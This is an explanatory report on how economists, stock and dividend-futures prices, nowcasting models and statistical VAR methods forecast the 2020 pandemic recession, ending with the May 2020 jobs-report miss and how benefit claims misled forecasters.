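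The Polish study did not test for herding, and disagreement can rise even while people shade their forecasts towards one another. It did find that economists partly reversed their revisions. In the April 2020 poll, they raised their unemployment forecasts for three quarters ahead by an average of 3.0 points, then cut them by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in the next three polls. Across horizons, a one-point upward revision tended to be followed by a downward one of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Rybacki and Gniazdowski interpreted this as overreaction, but noise of the kind Clements describes would also make revisions reverse. The April jump also dominates the sample, and it was a single event that all 31 economists shared.

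They suggest another motive that reputation and publicity don't quite cover. Banks expect their economists to give risk managers and the press a number, whether or not the evidence supports one. After the first lockdowns, they write, analysts published figures with little justification because their employers expected a view. The forecasts show some sign of this. From mid-2020, an economist's revisions to unemployment forecasts had no significant link to the same economist's revisions to forecasts of consumer spending three quarters ahead, although people who expect more job losses would normally expect households to spend less.

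## The stock market as a forecaster

Surveys collect economists' forecasts monthly or quarterly, but investors revise theirs all day by buying and selling shares. In 2020, American share prices fell before most economists cut their growth forecasts and started rising about two months before the forecasts did. However, the prices of dividend futures, contracts that pay out according to a single year's dividends, stayed low long after share prices had recovered. This is evidence against the conclusion of some commentators that investors had foreseen the recovery.

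### The path of the index

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies weighted by market value, set a record on 19 February 2020 and had fallen 34% by 23 March (Michigan Public, *The Big Comeback*, 2020). On 18 August it closed at 3,389.78, just above the February record of 3,386.15. That was 51.5% above its low, according to *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses* (Choe, Veiga and Troise, 2020). S&P Global (2020) called the episode the index's shortest bear market, a term usually used for a fall of 20% or more.

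| Date, 2020 | Event | S&P 500 | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | Little reaction | IMF: world growth of 3.3% in 2020 |
| 19 February | | Record, 3,386 | Journal panel, 13 February: US second quarter 1.9% |
| 20–22 February | Outbreaks in Italy, South Korea and Iran | Sharp falls begin | |
| 12 March | US travel ban on Europe, announced the day before | Largest daily fall since 1987 | Journal panel: second quarter −0.1% |
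| 16 March | Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to near zero on 15 March | About 30% below the peak | |
| 23 March | Federal Reserve announces more support, four days after California's stay-at-home order | Low, 34% below the peak | |
| 24 March | Congress nears agreement on a relief bill | Up almost 10% in a day | |
| 8 April | Most states under stay-at-home orders | | Journal panel: second quarter −25% |
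| 6 May | Some states reopening | About its level of October 2019 | Journal panel, 13 May: second quarter −32% |
| 20 July | | 3,251, 4% below the peak | |
| 18 August | | New record, 3,390 | Philadelphia panel, August: third quarter 19.1% |

Share prices reached their low a few weeks before output, which was lowest in April. The Bloomberg consensus forecast for the second quarter was still falling in late May.

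### Late in January, early in March

Investors were slow to react to the virus. China locked down a city of 11 million people on 23 January, and four weeks later American share prices were at a record. *Stock markets during COVID-19* (2022), a review of the research, concludes that markets took account of the pandemic only from late February. But investors still reacted before most forecasters. Prices were already falling fast on 26 February, when IMF staff wrote a memorandum describing a mainly Chinese problem, and in March, when the Journal's panel still expected a year of growth.

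Option prices show how little investors had allowed for a crash. The VIX, an index calculated from them, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, expressed as an annual rate. *Economic Uncertainty Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Altig, Baker and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was about 15 in January. Dividing by the square root of 12 gives a standard deviation of 4.3% for one month. The S&P 500 then fell 34% in 33 days, more than seven times that standard deviation. By 16 March the VIX had reached 82.7, its highest daily value since the series began in 1990, which implies a standard deviation of about 24% for a month.

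Investors who bought shares at the February peak and kept them had recovered their losses by 18 August. If a share price is a forecast of profits over several decades, the February price may have been reasonable and the March price too low.

### What a share price forecasts

A share entitles its owner to all the dividends the company will ever pay. Investors value a distant dividend at less than its face amount, so the price of an index is

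S = Σ E[Dₙ] / (1 + μₙ),

where E[Dₙ] is the dividend that investors expect n years from now and μₙ is the total return they require for waiting n years and bearing the risk. This required return is called the discount rate.

The S&P 500 traded at about 56 times its annual dividends when the pandemic began, so cancelling a year of dividends would have reduced its value by less than 2%. In *Coronavirus*, Gormsen and Koijen (2020) estimate that the first ten years of dividends account for only about 20% of the index's value, so even a decade without dividends would not explain its 34% fall. If discount rates had stayed the same, a fall that large would have required investors to expect dividends to be about a third lower forever.

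A change in the discount rate can explain such a fall much more easily. Suppose that dividends D grow at a constant rate g and that investors require a constant return r. The formula then simplifies to S = D/(r − g). When the price is 56 times dividends, r − g is 1.8%. If r rises by 0.9 percentage points, r − g becomes 2.7% and the price drops to 37 times dividends, a fall of 34%, even though forecasts of dividends haven't changed.

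Share prices can also rise during a recession if interest rates fall or investors become more willing to take risks. A one-third fall in an index is therefore not a forecast of any particular fall in output.

### Dividend futures

Dividend futures remove part of this ambiguity. The buyer of an S&P 500 dividend future agrees on a price for the dividends that the index's companies will pay in a given calendar year, and gains if they pay more. The Chicago exchange CME introduced the contracts in 2015, and by 2020 traders could buy one for each year to 2030, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Dividend Futures* (2020). The price for 2021 depends on what investors think will happen in 2021, whereas the index reflects their expectations for all future years.

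The price of a dividend future still includes a discount for risk:

F = E[D] / (1 + θ),

where θ is the return that investors require beyond the interest on safe bonds. Suppose they expect dividends of 63 and require an extra 5%, so that the future trades at 60. Bad news then cuts the price to 45, a fall of 25%. If frightened investors now require 12%, they expect dividends of 45 × 1.12, or 50.4, which is only 20% less than before.

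Gormsen and Koijen used this relation to show that, if θ did not fall during the crisis, the dividends investors expected cannot have fallen by more than the futures price. Calculating this limit requires no historical data. On 18 March, the limit was a fall of 43% for American dividends and 50% for European ones, both three years ahead. By 20 July, it was 17% and 28%, two years ahead.

They also made point estimates, which do rely on history. For each index, they calculated a yield that is higher when the futures price is lower relative to current dividends. They measured how well this yield had predicted dividend growth in the United States, Europe and Japan between 2006 and 2017, then applied that relationship to 2020 prices.

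To turn their estimate of dividend growth into one of GDP growth, they used the years from 1985 to 2019 in which American dividend growth was below average. In those years, GDP growth tended to be 0.22 percentage points lower for each point by which dividend growth was lower. On 20 July, their estimate of American dividend growth over the next year was 8 points lower than on 1 January, which implied a cut of about 2 points in GDP growth.

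| Date of prices | Dividend growth, US | Dividend growth, Europe | GDP growth, US | GDP growth, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March, as published that month | −28 | −25 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Late March, as published in September | | | almost −6 | almost −8 |
| 20 July | −8 | −14 | −2 | −3 |

All the figures are changes, in percentage points, from what the same method gave for 1 January.

The estimates for the two March dates differ mainly because the method changed. Gormsen and Koijen predicted GDP growth directly from futures prices in their first draft, dated 19 March. Multiplying that draft's 28-point cut in dividend growth by the later figure of 0.22 gives a cut of about 6 points in GDP growth, close to the trough they reported in September. This larger estimate was not available in March.

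In January, the Journal's panel had forecast growth of 1.9% for 2020, measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Subtracting the draft's 2.6 points gives −0.7%, and subtracting the later 6 points gives about −4%. Output actually fell by 0.9% on current figures and by about 2.5% on the first published ones. Against the current figure, the draft was almost exactly right and the later version was about 3 points too low. Against the first published figure, the draft was too high and the later version too low by similar amounts. The draft's success probably involved some luck, since the 2006–2017 data used to fit the method could not have shown that output would collapse for two months and then rebound.

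Gormsen and Koijen warned in March that the historical relation might break down, and by July it probably had. A cut of 2 points from normal growth implies that the economy will hardly grow over the following year. But American output grew 5.7% in 2021, on the first estimate, because it had fallen so far in 2020.

Their draft also listed economists' forecast changes up to 14 March. The Journal's panel had cut its forecast for American growth in 2020 by 0.7 points, Rabobank by 0.5 and Bank of America by 0.4. Futures prices implied a cut of 2.6 points by 18 March, but most of it came in the week after the panel had answered. On 11 March, they still implied a cut of less than 5% in American dividend growth, or roughly one point of GDP. Investors in these contracts were hardly earlier than the economists, but they didn't have to wait for the next survey to revise their forecasts.

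### What companies paid

American companies hardly reduced their dividends. S&P 500 companies paid a record $58.28 a share in 2020, up from $58.24 in 2019, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021). Their total payments fell from $485.5 billion to $483.2 billion.

In early May, futures prices had implied much lower dividends, about $415 billion for 2020, and another seven years before they returned to their 2019 level. The contract for 2021 stood at 44 index points, and dividends that year came to 60.40 points, 37% more. Economists' output forecasts that May were also too low, but economists expected GDP to recover around 2022, several years sooner than futures prices implied for dividends.

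Part of the shortfall is the discount for risk, and S&P noted at the time that the futures had tended to underestimate payouts. But an investor who bought the 2021 contract in May 2020 earned 37% in about 20 months, which seems too much for a risk premium alone. Gormsen, Koijen and Martin (2021), in *Implied dividend volatility and expected growth*, used the prices of options on dividends to measure the premium and found that most of the variation in futures prices came from changing expectations of growth. If so, investors did expect a long slump in dividends.

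Bank strategists were also too pessimistic. Goldman Sachs forecast that S&P 500 dividends would fall 25% in 2020, citing companies' high debts and stressed credit markets (Reuters, *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 dividends declining 25% in 2020*, 30 March 2020). Even so, its strategists thought investors were "overly pessimistic" about the size of the cut, according to Financial Advisor.

European dividends did fall, as the futures on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of the euro area's largest companies, show.

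| Date | Price of the 2020 contract, index points | Compared with 2019 dividends (122.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | 123.30 | +1% |
| 19 March 2020 | 91.40 | −25% |
| 3 April 2020 | 52.70 | −57% |
| Paid in 2020 | 83.03 | −32% |

Eurex, the exchange that lists the contracts, published the figures in *Pay dividends* (2021). Investors were too optimistic in mid-March and far too pessimistic two weeks later. In November, futures prices implied a 32% dividend cut (STOXX, 2020), but by then companies had announced most of the year's dividends.

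Much of the difference between the continents comes from regulators, who asked European banks and insurers to stop paying dividends and keep the cash to absorb losses. Companies in the Euro Stoxx 50 cancelled about a quarter of dividends and sharply reduced another 7%, according to Eurex's *Dividend derivatives*. A dividend skipped at a regulator's request says little about future GDP, and the relation between dividends and GDP that the Chicago professors used came from years without such requests.

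The 2008 crisis had seemed to support using futures prices as a forecast. Prices that autumn put a limit of almost 30% on the fall in American dividends two years ahead, and dividends did end up about 30% below their earlier trend. Reading futures prices the same way in 2020 would have been misleading. Assuming investors in January had expected dividends to grow 6% a year, payments in 2021 were only about 8% below that path.

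### The dispute over the "disconnect"

The latest unemployment rate was 10.2% when the S&P 500 set its new record in August. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *S&P 500 Record Close Relegates COVID-19 Sell-Off to History Books*, a summary of a Reuters report, describes a "disconnect" between a rally driven by government stimulus and an economy in recession. The Independent Institute commentary argues that share prices gave the earliest sign that forecasts were too gloomy, that economists ignored this sign, and that the disconnect was a "convenient invention" to explain it away.

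The timing supports this argument. Share prices began to rise on 24 March, while most forecasters were still cutting their forecasts in May. Economists then raised their forecasts over the rest of the year. But if investors foresaw the recovery of 2020 and 2021, the value they put on those years' dividends should have recovered too.

In *The Stock Market–Real Economy "Disconnect"*, Chen, Ibert and Vazquez-Grande (2020), three economists who worked at the Federal Reserve, split the index's value into near and distant dividends. They found that between 19 February and 1 September, the value of the next five years' dividends fell by 15%, while the value of all later dividends rose by 6.5%. The first five years' dividends make up about a tenth of the index's value, so the total change was 0.1 × −15 + 0.9 × 6.5, or about +4%. Zechner, Cejnek and Randl, in *The Covid-19 Pandemic and Corporate Dividend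 Policy*, report that the share of major indices' value coming from the first five years' dividends was still depressed at the end of the year.

When the market turned between 20 and 26 March, the S&P 500 rose by around 10%, but the prices of short-dated dividend futures slipped. Investors had become more confident about the distant future, or more willing to pay for distant dividends, but no more confident about the next two years.

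Rising values for distant dividends implied a recovery, but few economists doubted there would be one. The panels in May expected output to regain its old level within a few years. They misjudged how fast this would happen, and the prices of near-term dividends were wrong in the same direction.

Critics of the rally said a few giant companies had lifted the index. Chen and colleagues found that information technology companies plus Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google had recovered all their losses by September, while the rest of the index as a whole had not. Shares with low prices relative to their dividends were still about 10% below their February level.

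Financial Planning's *Stocks break first record since coronavirus upended markets* offers contrary evidence, reporting that the advance-decline line was near its peak. This line is a running total of the number of shares that rose each day minus the number that fell. It ignores the size of the moves, so a share that loses 30% over five falling days and regains half of that loss over forty rising days pushes the line up. The line shows that many companies took part in the rally, but their shares could still have been well below their old prices.

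Other countries' indices contained fewer such companies and recovered less. On 1 September London's FTSE 100 was down 21%, the Euro Stoxx 50 15% and Japan's Nikkei 225 1%. Output in 2020 also fell most in Britain, then in the euro area, Japan and the United States, so the four stock markets were in the same order as their economies. However, their price–dividend ratios before the pandemic were also in that order (22, 31, 51 and 56), and four cases are too few to tell whether an index did badly because its economy was weak or because it contained many banks and oil companies.

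The Federal Reserve's cut in interest rates to near zero on 15 March did not stop the fall, and share prices dropped by more than a tenth the next day. Its measures of 23 March coincided with the market's low. The review of stock market research attributes about a third of the recovery to the Federal Reserve. Gormsen and Koijen estimate that by 20 July the return investors required on shares was back at its pre-crisis level. Because interest rates were much lower, investors were demanding a larger premium over bonds than before, and the index would have been lower without the fall in rates.

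Stock prices can still be useful as forecasts when central banks support the economy, because cheap credit also helps companies survive and hire. But part of the rise came from lower interest rates alone, and that part gives no information about whether output would recover in 2020 or 2023.

Dividends from listed American firms are only loosely tied to GDP. In Gormsen and Koijen's data, the ups and downs of the two had a correlation of 54% from 1985 to 2019, so either explains less than a third of the variation in the other. In 2020 dividends were flat while output fell 2.1%.

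Uncertainty also eased sooner among investors than among businesses. Altig and colleagues found that the VIX was below 30 by early May. In their survey of private and listed American firms, managers estimate the probabilities of different rates of sales growth at their own firm over the next year. The spread of those answers roughly doubled in the spring, and in May it was still higher than at any time before the pandemic.

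## Nowcasts and statistical models

A nowcast covers only the current quarter. The Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York run the two best-known American nowcasting models. In the second quarter of 2020, Atlanta's estimates fell far too low but recovered just before the first official figure came out. New York's were nearly right in late May but then rose, finishing 19 percentage points above that figure.

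### How GDPNow works

The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, builds its estimate from the bottom up. Higgins (2014), who documented it, explains that it forecasts 13 components of GDP and combines them with the method BEA uses. Most components have a close relative among the monthly statistics, and a "bridge equation" turns one into the other. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, gives the equation for investment in business structures other than mines and wells:

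growth in investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending,

with both rates annualised and adjusted for prices. If construction spending falls at a 20% rate, the equation gives 0.95 − 19.4, or about −18.5%. The two series have had a correlation of 0.97 since 1985, so the equation leaves little doubt once the monthly data are in.

For most of the quarter, though, data for some months are missing. GDPNow forecasts them with a dynamic factor model, which condenses 126 monthly series into a single index of the economy's momentum. For components other than consumer spending and inventories, it also makes a forecast from past quarterly data alone and averages it with the bridge equation's forecast, which generally gets more weight as monthly data arrive. Nobody adjusts the estimate by hand. In its report of 9 June, the Atlanta Fed (2020) warned that the model reflected COVID-19 only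 through statistics already published.

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model worked well in calm years. From 2014 to 2019, its last estimate before each release missed the first official figure for GDP growth by an average of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the Blue Chip consensus (Atlanta Fed, 2021).

### April to July 2020

| Date, 2020 | GDPNow | New York Fed | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
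| End of March | | 0.3% | |
| 30 April | −12.1% | | Journal panel, 8 April: −25% |
| 12 May | −35.1% | | Philadelphia panel: −32.2% |
| 29 May | −51.2% | −35.5% | Bloomberg consensus, late May: −33.5% |
| 5 June | −49.1% | −25.5% | |
| 17–19 June | −45.5% | −19.0% | Goldman Sachs −33%, Merrill Lynch −35% |
| Early July | −35.2% | −15.3% | |
| 29–31 July | −32.1% | −13.7% | Consensus: −34.8% |
| First official figure, 30 July | −32.9% | −32.9% | −32.9% |

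GDPNow's figures up to 5 June come from the Atlanta Fed's report, and the mid-June row is from the blog Calculated Risk (2020). The early July figure is from FXStreet's *Atlanta Fed forecasts 35.2% GDP contraction in the second quarter* (2020), and the last is from Xinhua's *US Atlanta Fed model projects Q2 GDP to contract* (2020). The closing consensus is from investingLive's *The final tracking estimate from the Atlanta Fed*. Most of the New York Fed's figures come from four news reports by Sengezer: *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%* (2020), *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%* (2020), *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 stands at -15.3%* (2020) and *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020).

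GDPNow's first estimate for the second quarter came late, on 30 April, and showed too small a fall in GDP. The model had no monthly data for the quarter yet, and the March data covered only about two weeks of shutdowns. Economists on the Wall Street Journal's panel knew from the news that restaurants had closed, and three weeks earlier they had already forecast a fall twice as large.

Even the GDPNow estimate of 30 April depended on a change the Atlanta Fed made to the model that day. Until then, the program had replaced any value in its 126 data series that lay more than ten interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). According to the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025), this rule had hardly mattered before, but it flagged March's jump in jobless claims as an outlier.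 The bank dropped the rule because it would have smoothed away the start of the recession.

The April jobs report, published on 8 May, lowered the estimate from −17.6% to −34.9%. April's retail sales and industrial production lowered it to −42.8% a week later, and April's consumer spending lowered it to −51.2% on 29 May. It reached its lowest point, −53.8%, on 4 June.

April really was that bad, but GDPNow still had to estimate May and June. Suppose output was 98.7 in the first quarter and 88 in April. If it stayed at 88 through June, the second quarter would show an annualised fall of 36.8%. If it recovered to 90 in May and 94 in June, the fall would be 28.8%. If it sank to 85 and then 84, the fall would be 43.2%. These different paths for the two unpublished months change the headline figure by more than 14 points. GDPNow extrapolated the downward trend while the states were reopening.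 Its estimate climbed back as the May and June figures came in, and its final error was −0.8 points.

New York's model also uses common factors, but it derives GDP growth from them directly. When a statistic comes out, the program subtracts the model's prediction from it, multiplies the difference by a weight estimated from past data, and adds the result to the GDP growth estimate. In the week to 5 June, better-than-predicted labour, survey and trade data raised the nowcast by 10 percentage points, and it kept rising afterwards.

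The same May jobs report that corrected GDPNow therefore made New York's estimate worse, probably because the two models treat April differently. GDPNow adds up spending month by month, so April's lost sales stayed in the quarter's total however good June was. New York's estimate moved with each surprise in the data, and the model's weights came from decades when surprises were much smaller. A run of very large good surprises seems to have cancelled much of the bad one from April. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, found that once 2020 was in the sample, the nowcasts were most accurate 7 to 12 weeks before the official release and got worse afterwards, although new data should have improved them.

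The panels did better than either model for most of the quarter. In mid-May their forecasts were within about a point of the first official figure. GDPNow did not get that close until the last week of July, when it was closer than the consensus. Averaging the two models in mid-June would have given −32.3%, close to the first official figure, but only because each model was off by about 13 points in opposite directions.

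Over the six quarters to mid-2021, GDPNow's average error was 2.20 points, compared with 1.58 for the Blue Chip consensus. The Atlanta Fed calls this comparison unfair because the consensus averages 40 to 60 forecasts. Compared with individual members of the Journal's panel, GDPNow did especially badly only in the first and last quarters of 2020, when rising infections cut activity before the monthly statistics could show it. That is a fair defence of the model, but people who needed a forecast could have used the consensus instead.

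Siliverstovs's longer comparison, from 2002 to mid-2020, shows that such models are useful mainly in a handful of recession quarters. In expansions, the New York Fed's nowcasts made ten weeks before the release had a mean squared error 28% higher than a forecast that simply repeated the historical average growth rate. In recessions they were far more accurate than that average, which is easy to beat in a downturn because it always implies growth. At 20 weeks before the release, the second quarter of 2020 alone was enough to make the model more accurate than the average over the whole period.

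### Why models fitted to past data broke

Most statistical forecasting models are related to the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from the recent values of all of them. Forecasters usually estimate its coefficients by minimising the sum of squared errors, and squaring gives extreme months a very large influence on the estimates.

A model with one variable shows how much. Suppose next month's growth in employment equals b times this month's, plus a random shock. The estimate of b is

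b = Σ xₜxₜ₊₁ / Σ xₜ²,

where xₜ is growth in month t. Take 400 ordinary months in which growth typically differs from zero by 0.2 points and b is 0.5. The bottom sum is 400 × 0.04 = 16 and the top sum is 8. Now add one month of −14% followed by one of +2%, roughly what American payrolls did in April and May 2020. The bottom sum gains 196 and the top loses 28, so b becomes −20/212, or −0.09. One pair of months has outvoted 33 years, and the model now implies that job losses this month mean slight gains the next.

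In a full vector autoregression (VAR), the extreme data of 2020 distort dozens of coefficients at once. The econometrician Francis Diebold (2020) called the pandemic recession in some respects "a massive burst of noise" that could severely distort estimates and nowcasts.

Freezing the coefficients removes that distortion, but the old relationships still come from a different kind of recession. According to Higgins's 2025 figures, consumer spending is almost 70% of GDP but contributed less than investment to swings in quarterly growth from 2000 to 2019. In 2020, however, the government closed places where people spend money.

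### Leaving out the crisis months

The simplest fix is to estimate the model on data through 2019 and use the 2020 figures only as the starting point for the forecast. Schorfheide and Song did this in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020), using a VAR that combines 11 monthly and quarterly series. Their forecasts were more stable and reasonable than those from a model they re-estimated as new data came in.

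The model's forecasts were also very pessimistic. In Ho's comparison, its median forecasts from data available on 30 June 2020 put second-quarter GDP 12% below its level at the end of 2019 and investment 22% below. The actual falls were 10% and 9%.

The GDP forecast was respectable but not impressive. It put output 12% below its level in the fourth quarter of 2019, which implies an annualised fall of about 37% in the second quarter of 2020, almost exactly GDPNow's estimate on 1 July. In mid-May, with seven weeks less data, the Philadelphia panel's median forecasts had put output down 10.4%.

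In the recessions used to estimate the model, however, investment fell much further than output because those slumps lasted. A firm buying a machine cares about sales over the machine's whole life. If the machine lasts ten years, a lockdown that cuts sales by 30% for six months reduces its lifetime sales by 1.5%, while a slump that cuts sales by only 5% for five years reduces them by 2.5%, giving the firm more reason to cancel the order. Ho argues that forecasters could have used this reasoning at the time, since many already expected a short recession. The model could not take this into account because its estimates implied that any large fall in output would fade slowly.

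According to the published version, Schorfheide and Song (2024), the model did poorly in the second quarter and then matched the median of the Philadelphia panel. The panel also underestimated the recovery, so matching it was not a strong result.

The Atlanta Fed later adopted a similar fix. From April 2022, its equations for monthly data included a separate dummy variable for each month from March to December 2020. Each dummy absorbs whatever was unusual about its month, so that month no longer affects the other coefficients.

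### Letting the size of shocks jump

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, objected that throwing the months away discards what they reveal about uncertainty. They kept the data and let the shocks grow:

yₜ = c + Byₜ₋₁ + sₜuₜ.

Here yₜ is the list of variables, c and B are the coefficients (with one lag, for brevity), uₜ is a shock of ordinary size and sₜ multiplies it. The multiplier is 1 through February 2020, has a separate estimated value in each of March, April and May, and then decays towards 1 at an estimated rate.

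Dividing each month's equation by sₜ before estimating reduces the influence of the extreme months. In the employment example, growth of +2% where the old model predicted −7% is a shock about 50 times the usual size. With s = 50, the extreme pair's contributions shrink by a factor of 2,500, and b is 0.497, almost its old value. For estimating the coefficients, the method has about the same effect as deleting the extreme months, and Lenza and Primiceri accept deletion for that purpose.

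The two methods produce forecast ranges of different widths. A model estimated without data from April 2020 gives the next month's forecast a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If the multiplier is still 10 by then, the standard deviation should be 1.7. The 2020 paper says that ignoring the crisis months "vastly underestimates uncertainty" in forecasts. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it may do so.

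Ho says the method's forecast ranges suited the early months, but its central forecast missed how quickly unemployment would fall. The model's shocks were larger, but they still spread through the economy and faded as they had in earlier recessions. Giorgio Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti added a separate pandemic shock but assumed it would behave like earlier drivers of recessions, and their forecast also missed the rapid fall in unemployment.

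Serena Ng's later work, which Ho also reviews, added COVID-19 cases and hospitalisations to a model with data to December 2020. With these included, the other variables moved together much as before, and volatility was no higher than at its peaks in the 1970s, 1980s and 2007–09. The huge multipliers probably reflected one omitted cause, the pandemic itself. Forecasters could not have made this correction in April 2020, because nobody had the data to estimate how a wave of infections affects output.

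### Borrowing the errors of 2008

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, corrected their models' forecasts without changing the models. The models had been too optimistic in the financial crisis, so they added each model's errors from the third quarter of 2008 onwards, quarter by quarter, to its forecasts for 2020. They also applied the correction to other people's forecasts. The table shows the Philadelphia panel's median from before the lockdowns.

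| Annualised growth, 2020 | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | First published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.7% | −1.7% | −4.8% |
| Second quarter | 2.1% | −7.4% | −32.9% |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | −4.1% | 33.1% |
| Fourth quarter | 2.1% | −0.6% | 4.0% |

Correcting the models with their errors from the 2008 crisis and its aftermath halved the forecast error for the first quarter and reduced the second quarter's by about 25%. The New York Fed's second-quarter figure improved more, moving from 0.3% to −11.0%. From the summer on, the correction pushed forecasts the wrong way because the earlier errors reflected the slow recovery after 2008. Most of the uncorrected models that used industrial production correctly forecast that output would return to its old level during 2021, though partly because they had missed most of the fall. The corrected models did not forecast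 a full recovery even by the end of 2022.

Foroni and colleagues were encouraged that the corrected forecasts resembled one another. A single common pattern explained 65% of the variation across models before the correction and more than 94% after it. But adding similar corrections to a set of forecasts makes them more alike whether or not the corrections are right. As with herding, the resulting agreement is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

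Their models also forecast too large a fall in investment relative to the fall in GDP. According to Ho, they forecast annualised falls of 25% in investment and 10% in GDP, while the actual falls were 27% and 33%.

### Weekly data

Official figures for consumer spending in April 2020 came out on 29 May, but claims for unemployment benefit came out each Thursday for the week before, and data from card companies and Google could show spending and movement within days. The New York Fed combined daily and weekly series into a Weekly Economic Index, which it launched at the end of March, when its nowcast for the second quarter was still positive. The New York Fed's *Tracking the COVID‑19 Economy with the Weekly Economic Index (WEI)* (2020) judged that the index had measured GDP growth "remarkably well" so far that year.

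Fast data were most useful for detecting the fall and less reliable about the rebound. IHS Markit's *US Monthly GDP Index for July 2020* (2020) put July's output 32.6% above the second-quarter average at an annual rate, so third-quarter growth would be about that much if output held steady. The firm forecast growth of 28.7%, which implied declines in August and September. Small-business revenues had been slipping since early July, and the Weekly Economic Index pointed to growth below that forecast. The first official figure was 33.1%, so if the July estimate was right, output did not decline over the next two months.

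Each series has its own weakness. Jobless claims count people who lose work but not those whose employers call them back, which misled forecasters of the May jobs report. Card spending rises when shoppers switch from cash, even if they buy no more. Google's mobility figures began in 2020, so forecasters could not use earlier recessions to estimate how much output falls with a given drop in movement, and that relationship could change as firms learned to work remotely. GDPNow uses neither card nor mobility data.

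### Machine learning and hindsight

Some machine-learning methods cannot forecast a record. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from similar past cases, so its forecast always lies between the lowest and highest values in its training data. Trained on American quarterly growth up to 2019, it could not have forecast a fall deeper than the 10.0% of early 1958. Linear models can have the opposite weakness, forecasting falls too large to be possible. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, rebuilt it to cope with large shocks, and reran it on the data available each week in 2020. When the April jobs figures were added, the estimate for second-quarter growth dropped to −143.1%, an annualised fall larger than the whole economy.

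The rebuilt model's final estimate for the second quarter was −36.6%, much closer to the first official figure than the original model's −13.7%. But its stated uncertainty was far too small. The range meant to hold the outcome 68% of the time was 2.8 points wide, and the first official figure lay 3.7 points from its centre. For the third quarter, the final estimate was 24.9%, with a range 2.7 points wide, and the first official figure was 33.1%.

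The rerun also benefited from hindsight. Its designers gave it a special COVID factor that operates only from March to September 2020, and nobody could have known those dates on 1 April. Using only the data published by each date does not remove this advantage, because the designers chose the model's form after seeing the whole episode.

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have the same problem in a more severe form. The training data of a model trained on text written after July 2020 probably includes the figure of −32.9% many times. Asking the model to forecast as if it were still April 2020 does not remove what it learned, so its answer may be recall presented as reasoning. If such a model beats the Philadelphia panel on 2020, that is not evidence of which would do better in the next crisis.

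Comparisons are more reliable when they use only quarters after a language model's training text ends, or a model trained only on older text. The first option leaves few quarters, mostly calm ones. Siliverstovs's results suggest that calm quarters are a weak test of forecasting skill, since even the New York Fed's nowcast could barely match the historical average in them.

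## The May 2020 jobs report and forecasts of unemployment

The jobs report that changed the estimates of both nowcasting models in June 2020 was also the one economists had forecast worst. Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the change in the number of jobs on employers' payrolls from a survey of businesses, and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. It published the figures for May on 5 June. Bloomberg's *Economists Have Biggest Miss Ever in U.S. Jobs-Report Shocker* compares them with the forecasts of the 78 economists Bloomberg had polled.

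| May 2020 | Consensus forecast | Most optimistic forecast | First published figure | Error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payroll jobs | −7.5 million | −0.8 million | +2.5 million | +10.0 million |
| Unemployment rate | 19.5% | | 13.3% | −6.2 points |

The consensus forecast for unemployment comes from Lambert (2020), in *The U.S. unemployment rate fell in May to 13.3%*. Other forecasts were no closer. Calculated Risk (2020), in *May Employment Report*, quotes a consensus of 8.25 million jobs lost.

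The May 2020 miss was about 31 times as large as the previous record in Bloomberg's data, which go back to 1996. That record was a miss of 318,000 jobs in February 2003. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because payrolls in those data had never moved by even a million in a month before 2020, and they had just fallen by 20.7 million in April. A better comparison is with a simple rule, such as always forecasting no change, which would have missed by 2.5 million jobs. All 78 economists did worse than that, and even the most optimistic missed by 3.3 million.

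The Bureau of Labor Statistics' next report, *The Employment Situation* (2020), raised May's gain to 2.7 million jobs, which increases the median forecast's error to 10.2 million. The bureau had also cut its March and April estimates by a combined 642,000 jobs when it published the May figures. The number of people on payrolls in May was therefore about 9.4 million above what the median forecast implied, a slightly smaller miss.

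### What benefit claims leave out

To forecast May employment, economists could look to initial claims, the weekly count of new applications for unemployment benefits, which ran in the millions that spring. In *Surprise May increase in employment and drop in unemployment* (2020), now published by S&P Global, IHS Markit's forecasters explained four days after the report that they had expected employment to fall because of the claims filed between the April and May surveys. People who go back to work do not file anything, so initial claims reflect only job separations, as the forecasters noted.

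Both surveys measure the middle of the month, so the May report compares mid-May with mid-April. Over those four weeks,

change in employment = hires and recalls − separations.

Claims are a rough measure of separations only. The invented figures below, in millions, have employment rising while claims stay very high.

| | New claims | Hires and recalls | Employment at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
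| April survey | | | 130.0 |
| Week 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 128.0 |
| Week 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 128.0 |
| Week 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 129.5 |
| Week 4 (May survey) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 132.5 |

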